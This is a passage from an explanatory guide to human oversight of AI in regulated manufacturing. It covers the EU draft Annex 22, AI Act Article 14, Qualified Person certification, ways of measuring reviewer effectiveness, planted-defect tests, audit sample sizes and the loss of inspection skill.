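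The text PIC/S published applies to models in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that learned from data, don't change during use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic).

For example, the draft would allow a frozen image classifier that always gives the same score to the same photograph of a vial, but not one that keeps learning from inspectors' corrections during the shift. A manufacturer could presumably collect those corrections, train a new version and freeze it, but would then have to retest the model or fully justify not doing so.

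Determinism gives the manufacturer a repeatable test. If an inspector asks why the model passed a certain vial in March, staff can run the old image through the same version and get the same result. This doesn't make the model accurate, since a bad classifier can make the same mistake every time.

### Limits on generative AI

Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical GMP applications. They may use them in non-critical work if qualified and trained people are always responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

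Some uses of a language model are hard to classify as critical or non-critical. A model that decides whether to release a batch is plainly critical, while one that drafts an invitation to a training course is not. Drafting a drug specification falls somewhere between, because the specification directly determines which batches pass, but a person approves the draft before anyone uses it. One could argue that this approval breaks the direct link between the model and the product. One could also argue that a tired reviewer may miss an error, which would then affect every later batch.

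If the second reading is right, Purolea's use of AI would have violated the European draft even with a careful review, whereas the FDA would allow it. A few examples of critical and non-critical documents in the final text could settle which reading is right.

The draft excludes language models by name because of its rule against models that might give different outputs for the same input. An engineer can configure some language models to give nearly repeatable answers, which would weaken this reason, but the draft would still exclude them.

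### When a person makes the decision

Two clauses of the draft apply when a model only advises a human operator and the manufacturer has put less effort into testing it because a person makes the decision. Clause 3.3 requires the description of the model's intended use to include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should also monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model, someone may have to review or test every output.

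Suppose a model marks suspect vials and an inspector decides which to reject. If the manufacturer has tested the model on only a few hundred vials, it has to specify what the inspector does, such as turning each vial under a lamp, rather than just write "human in the loop" in the file. It also has to train her, record her reviews and check whether she performs consistently.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a trade-off in which less testing of the model means more monitoring of the person. Bhandari thinks most teams will find the monitoring harder because they have much more practice at testing software.

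It may also be a poor trade for safety. Reviewers tend to trust the AI's verdict, so a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly relies more on them to catch mistakes they are inclined to accept. The draft doesn't mention this tendency.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern across them. Bhandari advised a drug company whose AI tool classified the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When they compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations as medium or low, although some should have been high.

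The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while the site with the low ratings did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a lower rating when it didn't find them. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is believable. A second signature on each classification would probably not have helped, because the second reviewer would have seen the same plausible record.

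Other clauses of the draft address this kind of error. A manufacturer has to describe the inputs a model will receive, including rare ones, and divide them into subgroups such as sites, equipment or types of defect where relevant. It must also monitor whether inputs still fit that description. If the company had treated the packaging site as a subgroup and tested it, it could have found the low ratings before the tool went into use.

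### Tests, thresholds and "undecided" results

Before the test begins, a process expert has to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If inspectors catch 85% of defective vials in a realistic test, a model that replaces them has to catch at least 85%. The manufacturer should presumably also compare how many good vials each rejects, because a model could catch every defect by rejecting everything.

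This clause requires the manufacturer to measure the error rate of its human inspectors before it can show that the model is good enough. Drapeau says, without offering a survey, that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

Another clause requires a review of the features behind the model's decisions as part of approving the test results. Suppose all the defective vials in a test came from one tray, and a heat map shows that the model relied on the tray's label. The model could get a perfect score and still be useless on the next tray, but a reviewer who saw only the score would approve it.

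The draft requires a suitable confidence threshold so that the model makes predictions only when appropriate, and the test should log confidence scores where applicable. It does not specify a number for the threshold or who should handle a case that the model marks "undecided", so a manufacturer would have to name that person in its own procedure.

The draft explicitly mentions two people working together only for test data. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the same model, since they might tune it to the test. If a company is too small to keep the groups apart, someone who may have seen the data can work on training only when paired with a colleague who has not. This pairing, which the draft calls the "4-eyes principle", protects the test's independence from training and does not apply to approving vials.

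### Objections to the draft

The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February 2026 meeting between the European Medicines Agency (EMA), national regulators and industry (EMA, 2026). The total indicates how much interest the draft attracted, but the notes don't break the comments down, so they don't show how many people opposed it.

At that meeting, industry associations asked for more flexibility. They wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications if a robust framework controlled the risks. They also asked for practical templates and examples, and for requirements that distinguish high-risk uses from low-risk ones. Regulators replied that they had no position yet and that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. ISPE's objection to reviewing every output of less tested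 models, described earlier, was part of the same consultation.

Drapeau makes a more technical criticism. He accepts that the draft's controls are sound for ordinary classifiers but argues that several fit language models badly:

- A manufacturer usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so it can't prove that its test cases were absent from them.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.
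- The probability a language model gives to its next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold may fail on a fluent mistake.
- A supplier that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing.

These are better reasons for caution than the fact that a language model may word its answer differently from one run to the next, because drug makers already control processes that vary, including biological tests and manual work.

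The point about training data is somewhat overstated, though. The draft lets a manufacturer collect test data after training has finished, so a company could fix the model version and test it on deviation reports written afterwards, which can't be in its training data. The test would not be perfect, because the training data might still include older, nearly identical reports. Running the fixed version on the company's own computers would also prevent the supplier from changing it. Neither step would make the model's confidence reliable.

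Drapeau proposes qualifying the person and the software together. A reviewer would qualify for one task on one version of one system, and the company would reassess her if any of these changed. Her test would impose realistic time pressure and include specific failures, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact. This is more demanding than a general course on AI risks, and it could become a burden if a supplier updates its model every month and a site has fifty reviewers.

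### The June 2026 workshop and the current position

EMA is still considering the consultation results, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for its workshop on Annex 22. The responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, so EMA asked experts about guardrails, which are controls that restrict what a model can do or catch its mistakes. EMA held an open session on 30 June, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day.

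EMA asked what human oversight a plant still needs once guardrails are in place, and how to escalate a case in time when a guardrail fails. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". This last question matters most for tiered approval because, if such decisions exist, using AI for them would remain forbidden regardless of how many people approved it.

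EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. It gave human oversight 35 minutes, plus 20 for questions. EMA had also invited academics and regulators, but with these topic leads, the open session was likely to focus on how to permit generative AI rather than whether to permit it.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but by 16 June its *Final Minutes* (2026) listed publication for early 2027. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that, under their work plan, the inspectors are due to deliver a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which is compatible with publication a few months later. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that the review of comments is complete.

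Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of 4 November 2026. Manufacturers can use the draft to prepare, but its ban on generative AI is the part most likely to change. The clauses on the operator's responsibility are a safer basis for planning, because human review would become more important if language models were allowed.

### The Qualified Person

European law requires a Qualified Person, a role it introduced in 1975, to certify that the manufacturer made and checked each batch of medicine in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Directive 2001/83/EC sets education and experience requirements for the role, and the manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available.

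Annex 16 of the GMP guide allows trained staff and outside companies to carry out many of the tasks behind a Qualified Person's certification of a batch, such as auditing suppliers or checking test results. The Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that this reliance on others is well founded. Only the Qualified Person can certify the batch, and the certification goes into a register before the batch can enter the market.

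An AI system could help prepare the evidence, for example by comparing the temperature record with the approved range or finding a missing signature in a 300-page batch file. But it can't certify the batch, because the law gives that power to a human with specified qualifications. A company that is short of staff also can't have the software apply the Qualified Person's electronic signature overnight.

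Regulators also limit what a human can approve. Under Annex 16, a Qualified Person may consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation in its manufacture or testing, but only if the product still meets its registered specifications. The Qualified Person therefore cannot certify an ordinary medicine that is out of specification, whereas an aerospace customer can grant a concession for an out-of-specification bracket.

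AI could worsen one weakness of this arrangement. If the Qualified Person reads a two-page AI summary instead of the 300-page file, they could certify a batch without knowing about a problem the summary left out. Preparing such a summary may also count as a critical use of generative AI under the draft annex. It would be safer to have ordinary software list every deviation and failed test in full, and to let the Qualified Person open the original records.

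### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
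- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the plant that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A system could act by itself as long as a trained operator watches it and can realistically understand and stop it. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. If an action takes effect too quickly for anyone to intervene, a stop button alone probably wouldn't provide effective oversight, and approval beforehand might be the only workable measure.

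Article 14(5) of the Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule doesn't apply to decisions about solder joints, vials or maintenance orders. It also doesn't apply to a door that checks whether an employee's face matches her badge, because the Act treats one-to-one verification separately.

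### When factory AI is high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and much factory AI is outside that category. There are two main ways in.

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close is a safety component because its failure could injure a worker. A camera that inspects circuit boards normally isn't a component of those boards, and a missed solder defect doesn't by itself make the camera high-risk under this test.

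An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed area most relevant to factories is employment, which includes AI that evaluates workers or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. This could affect how a plant monitors its reviewers. A model that scores an inspector's performance and recommends whether to keep her on the job could well be high-risk, even if the inspection model she supervises is not. A spreadsheet that counts her missed defects would not be, because it is not an AI system.

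The medicines directive is not among the product laws that trigger the first test. A model that inspects vials at a drug plant may therefore be "critical" under draft Annex 22 without being high-risk under the AI Act. Managers should assess the two categories separately, because the similar terms could lead someone to assume that one classification determines the other.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

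The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed the high-risk rules. They originally applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), a software vendor's article, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Under the political agreement on the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk requirements also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission can instead add corresponding safety requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation. Machine builders had complained that they would have to comply with two overlapping laws.

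The rules on human oversight of the robot in the earlier example would then come mainly from machinery law. That law already sets requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour, including that people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. A plant buying such a robot should have the supplier state in writing which requirements the robot meets, because the detailed requirements for AI may come after the robot is delivered.

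The change makes little difference to ordinary quality inspection, which was mostly outside the high-risk category anyway.

### Where the law demands a second signature

Few of these rules literally require two signatures. The clearest example is another US drug regulation, 21 CFR 211.186, which requires one person to prepare, date and sign a master production record and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. Purolea's AI agents wrote master production records, among other documents. An AI agent can't provide either signature, so a firm that uses one to write the record still needs two people to sign it. The quality unit also has to approve the content.

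The US rules also cover machines that take over part of a job. When workers add an ingredient to a batch, one person normally adds it and another verifies it. If automated equipment adds the ingredient, 21 CFR 211.101 requires only one person, to verify the addition. The company must also calibrate and check the equipment under a written programme. These rules were written for equipment such as automatic scales, and a language model would be much harder to verify, but having a machine perform the step and a person verify it works for AI too.

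| Duty | What people must do | Is a separate sign-off required? |
|---|---|---|
| US master production record | One person prepares and signs it, and another independently checks and signs it | Yes, with two signatures |
| US drug procedure or specification | The quality unit approves or rejects it | Yes, whoever or whatever drafted it |
| EU medicine batch | The Qualified Person certifies it | Yes |
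| AI advice to an operator under draft Annex 22 | A trained operator decides, and the company monitors and records the reviews | Not as a general rule, though every output may need review |
| High-risk AI under Article 14 | A competent person oversees the system and can override or stop it | No |
| Remote biometric identification under Article 14 | At least two people separately verify a match | Two confirmations, subject to exceptions |

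The pump-board plant makes no medicines, and its inspection camera is probably not high-risk, so none of these laws would require a second signature before the plant releases a flagged board. ISO 9001 largely lets the company choose who decides, so the requirement has to come from the plant's own authority matrix or its customers' contracts. A customer that makes pumps for hospitals, for example, could require by contract that an inspector outside production sign for every board the camera has flagged.

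## Checking whether the tiers work

A customer can require an inspector's signature on every flagged board, but the signatures don't show whether she catches any mistakes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of human oversight will range from checklists to experiments that measure whether it works. A plant could pass a checklist even if its reviewer approves everything. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own validation, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

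### What to measure at each tier

| Tier | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| First | Slip rate | Defects that nobody has looked for |
| First | Share of good items flagged | A rise in slips, because a more lenient system also makes fewer false calls |
| Second | Override rate | Whether the AI system was right |
| Second | Share of overrides later proved right | Mistakes the reviewer never overrode |
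| Second | Approvals given without opening the evidence | Evidence she opened but didn't read |
| Both | Waiting time | A few very long waits behind a short average |

If nine boards wait two minutes and one waits three hours, the average is about 20 minutes, which is not close to any board's actual wait. The plant should report the longest waits as well as the average.

Software can log whether a reviewer opened the images before she approved a case. If she approves 200 cases in a shift and opens the images for 30, she based the other 170 approvals on the AI system's summary. This figure is useful for finding problems but is a bad target, because reviewers can easily open an image without looking at it.

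In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends counting unmodified approvals separately from those where the reviewer changed the proposal. If a buyer halves every order before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the software would order twice as much as needed if it acted alone. Jarmak also warns that leaving out rejected and timed-out proposals makes the system look better than it is.

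### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose two inspectors each review 1,000 AI decisions.

| | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI decisions | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions she overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Correct decisions she overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides later proved right | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions she lets through | 2 | 82 |

Inspector A has a good model and catches 90% of its mistakes, while Inspector B has a poor model and catches 18%. Their manager can't tell them apart, because in ordinary production nobody knows the numbers in the first and last rows.

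*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that only looks like control. Its signs of real review include override quality, escalation rates, near-miss reports and whether reviewers could change outcomes. These are worth tracking, but as the table shows, reviewers can make good overrides and still miss many mistakes.

### Planted defects

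Planting mistakes can show which inspectors catch the AI system's errors. A quality engineer takes boards with confirmed defects, has the software show each one with a false "pass" from the AI system, and mixes them into the inspector's ordinary work. The engineer also includes good boards with a false "reject" to test whether the inspector corrects those too. The software must keep all the test boards on hold whatever the inspector decides, so that none reaches a customer.

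Airport software similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that unrealistic images could make the method less effective. Likewise, in a factory, a joint that an engineer has cut with a knife may be much easier to spot than a natural crack.

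Planting defective test boards also makes defects more common. If one in 2,000 boards is defective and the factory adds one test board per 100, the inspector sees about 21 times as many defects as before, so her score won't measure how well she inspects without test boards. The simplest solution is to plant them permanently.

The reviewer may also find planted defects easier to spot than the ones the AI system misses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes measuring this by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the first tier's mistakes by her miss rate on independently planted ones. If she misses 60% of the first tier's mistakes and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which suggests that she and the AI system share blind spots. The test set should therefore include defects that the AI system has actually missed, such as those on boards returned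 by customers.

The same boards can show whether the AI verdict helps her. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing people with and without the automated checker, and also testing the checker alone. They use a score from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of defects caught) − *z*(share of good items rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An inspector who catches 50% of defects and rejects 5% of good items has a *d′* of 1.645. If her evidence and the checker's are independent, the square of their combined *d′* is the sum of the squares of their individual scores. With a checker that scores 2.5, she should reach √(1.645² + 2.5²), or about 2.99, and catch 91% of defects while still rejecting 5% of good items.

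If she catches only 80%, she does no better than the checker alone. Either their evidence overlaps or she isn't making full use of the checker's evidence, perhaps because she defers to the checker. The screen may also account for part of the shortfall, since a bare "pass" or "fail" gives her less information than a score.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 defective and 100 good items gives an estimate of this inspector's *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. At a fixed 5% false-call rate, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 31% and 69%.

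### Blind re-review

Planted defects test only the kinds of defect someone thought to plant. A blind re-review uses real cases instead. A second qualified inspector re-examines a random sample of finished decisions without seeing any earlier verdict.

The two methods work best together because their combined results can explain why an inspector rarely overrides the model. If she catches the planted mistakes and re-review finds few errors in her approvals, she rarely overrides the model because it is good. If she misses planted mistakes and re-review finds many errors, she is inattentive or can't see the defects. If she misses planted mistakes but re-review finds few errors, the model is good and she adds little, which the plant may not notice until the model gets worse.

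The second inspector can be wrong too. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) tested an inspection model against human labels. Most of the model's apparent false alarms turned out to be subtle defects that the human inspectors had missed. A plant should settle disagreements with stronger evidence, such as an X-ray or a cut through the joint. It should also check a few parts on which the inspectors agreed in the same way, since both may have missed the same defect.

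### How many defects an audit needs

Suppose a plant wants software to clear flagged joints without human review, provided its slip rate is at most 1%. If the true slip rate is *p*, the chance that the software misses none of *n* independent defects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest slip rate still plausible at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

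To show a slip rate of at most 1%, the software therefore has to catch every one of about 300 true defects. If 1% of flagged joints are defective, people have to fully review about 30,000 randomly chosen flagged joints to find that many.

| Slip rate to rule out | True defects, none missed | Flagged joints to review | Time at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 75 hours |
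| Above 5% | 60 | 6,000 | 150 hours |
| Above 2% | 150 | 15,000 | 375 hours |
| Above 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 750 hours |

Even software with a true slip rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting through 300 defects without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 475 defects. The plant has to choose its test plan beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives bad software more chances to pass.

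The calculation also assumes that the reviewers find every defect. If they overlook 20%, the plant needs 37,500 joints to find 300 defects, and the reviewers may overlook the same defects that the software misses. Defects from one badly printed batch are not independent tests, so the sample should cover many weeks, products and suppliers.

Detecting bad software takes far fewer defects. Software that misses 7% of defects has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the first 50. One miss isn't proof, because software that misses only 1% would also miss at least one about 40% of the time, but it is a good reason to keep the review in place.

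These defects are easiest to collect before automation, while operators still check every flagged joint as part of their normal work. The Siemens line described earlier had about 35 labelled defects a day, enough to reach 300 in nine days, although nine days would cover too little variation. Once software clears joints by itself, operators no longer label those joints, and every further check is extra work.

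### Sampling and customer returns

After automation, a simple random sample contains few defects. Jarmak illustrates this with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Stratified sampling uses the inspector's time better. The plant sorts items into groups by risk, checks a larger share of the risky ones, and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the software cleared 10,000 flagged joints last month, 1,000 of them close to its cut-off. An inspector checks 500 of those and finds four defects, then checks 300 of the other 9,000 and finds one. She checked one in two joints in the first group and one in 30 in the second, so the estimate is (4 × 2) + (1 × 30) = 38 missed defects. If operators found another 462 defects among the joints the software sent them,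 the slip rate is 38 out of 500, or 7.6%.

If the plant had checked only joints near the cut-off, it would have estimated eight missed defects. Plants also need to sample some of the confident decisions, because a model can be very confident about a material that wasn't in its training data. The estimate for confident decisions is also the least certain, because one defect in 300 sampled joints is compatible with anything from about one to 170 defects in the whole group.

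Customer returns don't depend on the plant's own inspectors, but if a weak joint takes six months to fail, a plant that makes 10,000 boards a day will have shipped about 1.25 million more boards by then. Some customers will also throw away a failed board without telling anyone, so a lack of returns proves little. Each return is still useful because the plant can look up the original image, find out which tier missed the defect, and add the case to its test set.

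### What a small plant can do

If a small plant flags 50 joints a day and 1% are defective, it finds one defect every two days. Finding 300 defects would take 600 working days, and by then the plant would probably have changed a supplier or a camera.

The plant could settle for a weaker claim. Seeing 30 defects would take 60 working days, and if none were missed, the plant could rule out a slip rate above 10%. That may be good enough for a cosmetic scratch if a later check would catch anything serious. The plant could also pool results with another plant that uses the same model and camera on similar boards, or ask the supplier for test results on boards like the plant's.

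A plant of any size can run sixty known defective boards, covering the most dangerous defects, past the camera every month to check that the system still recognises them. This check can't measure how often the system misses defects in ordinary production, because the plant chose the boards. If a small plant can't get enough evidence for a dangerous class of decision, a person should keep signing off on those decisions. This takes less time than in a big plant, because 50 joints take only 75 minutes a day to review.

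### Moving authority between tiers

Jarmak advises giving AI agents wider authority one class of action at a time, because success with one class is little evidence of success with another. In a factory, a thousand good decisions to reorder screws don't show that the software can release boards. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to widen authority once people approve about 95% of an agent's proposals unchanged. Inspector B would approve 98%, enough to meet that threshold, and Jarmak notes that no measurement supports the 95% figure.

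A plant could use these steps before it automates a class:

1. The quality department defines the class and sets the slip limit before anyone sees the results.
2. The model runs in a shadow trial, in which it decides but doesn't act. Inspectors keep making the real decisions and can't see the model's, so their labels stay independent.
3. The trial continues until it has enough true defects and has covered every shift, product and supplier in the class.
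4. Engineers test whether people can still stop the system. They reject an action, disconnect a component, and check that nothing goes ahead.
5. A named person from the quality department signs an approval for that model version, with an expiry date and a plan for continued sampling.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Jarmak built an approval queue for an AI agent and later found that some scripts skipped it when a component was missing. The queue could show an approval even though the action had bypassed the human approver. A plant should run this test on boards that can't ship.

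For some decisions there will never be enough evidence, because the worst failures are too rare to measure. Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage, however well the system has performed.

The plant also needs to decide in advance what will bring human review back:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A missed defect that could injure someone | Full review at once, and a hold on similar boards |
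| A miss on a known defective board | Full review until an engineer finds the cause |
| A sample that puts the slip rate above the limit | Full review and a new shadow trial |
| An unusual change in the share of joints cleared | A larger sample the same day |
| An overdue sample | Full review until the results are in |
| A new model, camera, material or supplier | Full review until the quality department approves the new setup |

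Any inspector should be able to restore review, but only the quality department should be able to remove it. The plant needs people ready for the extra work. If software clears 80% of flagged joints, restoring review multiplies the inspectors' workload by five.

After changing the model, the plant can test the new version on stored images that have known answers and weren't used to train it, and may have a first result within hours. Stored images are much less useful after a change of camera or material, because the new images will look different, so the plant then needs another shadow trial.

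### What a decision record must hold

Suppose a pump fails in a hospital and the customer asks why the plant released its control board. Someone who wasn't involved should be able to answer from the record, which needs to contain:

- the board's serial number and the decision requested
- the original images and measurements, or a protected link to them
- the versions of the model, its thresholds and the approval rules in force
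- the AI system's recommendation, its confidence and any warnings
- the name of each person who decided, their authority for this class, and the evidence they opened
- the time of each step, any changes they made and their reasons
- the action the software carried out, which may differ from the one they approved
- later results, such as a failed test, a return or a reversal.

When someone corrects an entry, the record should keep both the original and the correction. It should also include refused and expired requests. The model version is especially easy to lose. If the record shows only "AI inspection: pass", nobody can tell whether the version that passed the board in March is the one engineers replaced in April because it missed cracks.

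Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring data, a model's history and human accountability. A factory may have the image in one system, the model version in another and the signature in a third. A plant can test its records by picking 20 old decisions at random and asking someone to reconstruct each one. If that person can't identify the model version for six of them, the plant knows to fix its version records before a customer asks for them.

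### Loss of inspection skill

Restoring human review works only if inspectors still have the skill to find defects. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a camera that checks kitchen hoods at a factory in Turkey. With the robot, operators looked at the component 82% fewer times during inspection, and the station needed one operator instead of three. The operators remained confident in their abilities, so asking them would probably not reveal a loss of skill. The study showed a large loss of practice but didn't test whether anyone became worse at finding defects without the AI.

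The most direct evidence on skill comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured loss of skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports several published objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, didn't fall significantly.

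A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after. These figures are uncertain enough that skill may have declined modestly, though probably not as much as in Poland. The trial also can't show what happens after years of use, since most doctors did only about 100 to 300 colonoscopies with the AI.

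Some industries require regular practice anyway. According to Gan and Gan, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A plant could likewise require each inspector to spend two hours a week inspecting without AI and to pass a test with planted defects every quarter. Blind re-reviews can provide some of this practice.

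Gan and Gan also show why a better AI checker can leave a plant less prepared for the checker's failure. In their simulation, an organisation with a very good checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. It had little reason to have its people practise, so they caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. An organisation with a weaker checker kept practising and caught 75% without it. These results come from a model, not a workplace, but the incentive to skip practice is plausible.

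Retraining can't help on the day the camera fails. If inspectors lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to work, they need to start about 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it before the training takes effect. Until then, the plant can tell inspectors to reject anything doubtful. In the simulation, allowing false alarms on 20% of good items instead of 5% raised detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. Almost half the errors still get through, so where a missed defect could injure someone, the plant should stop the line until the camera works again.
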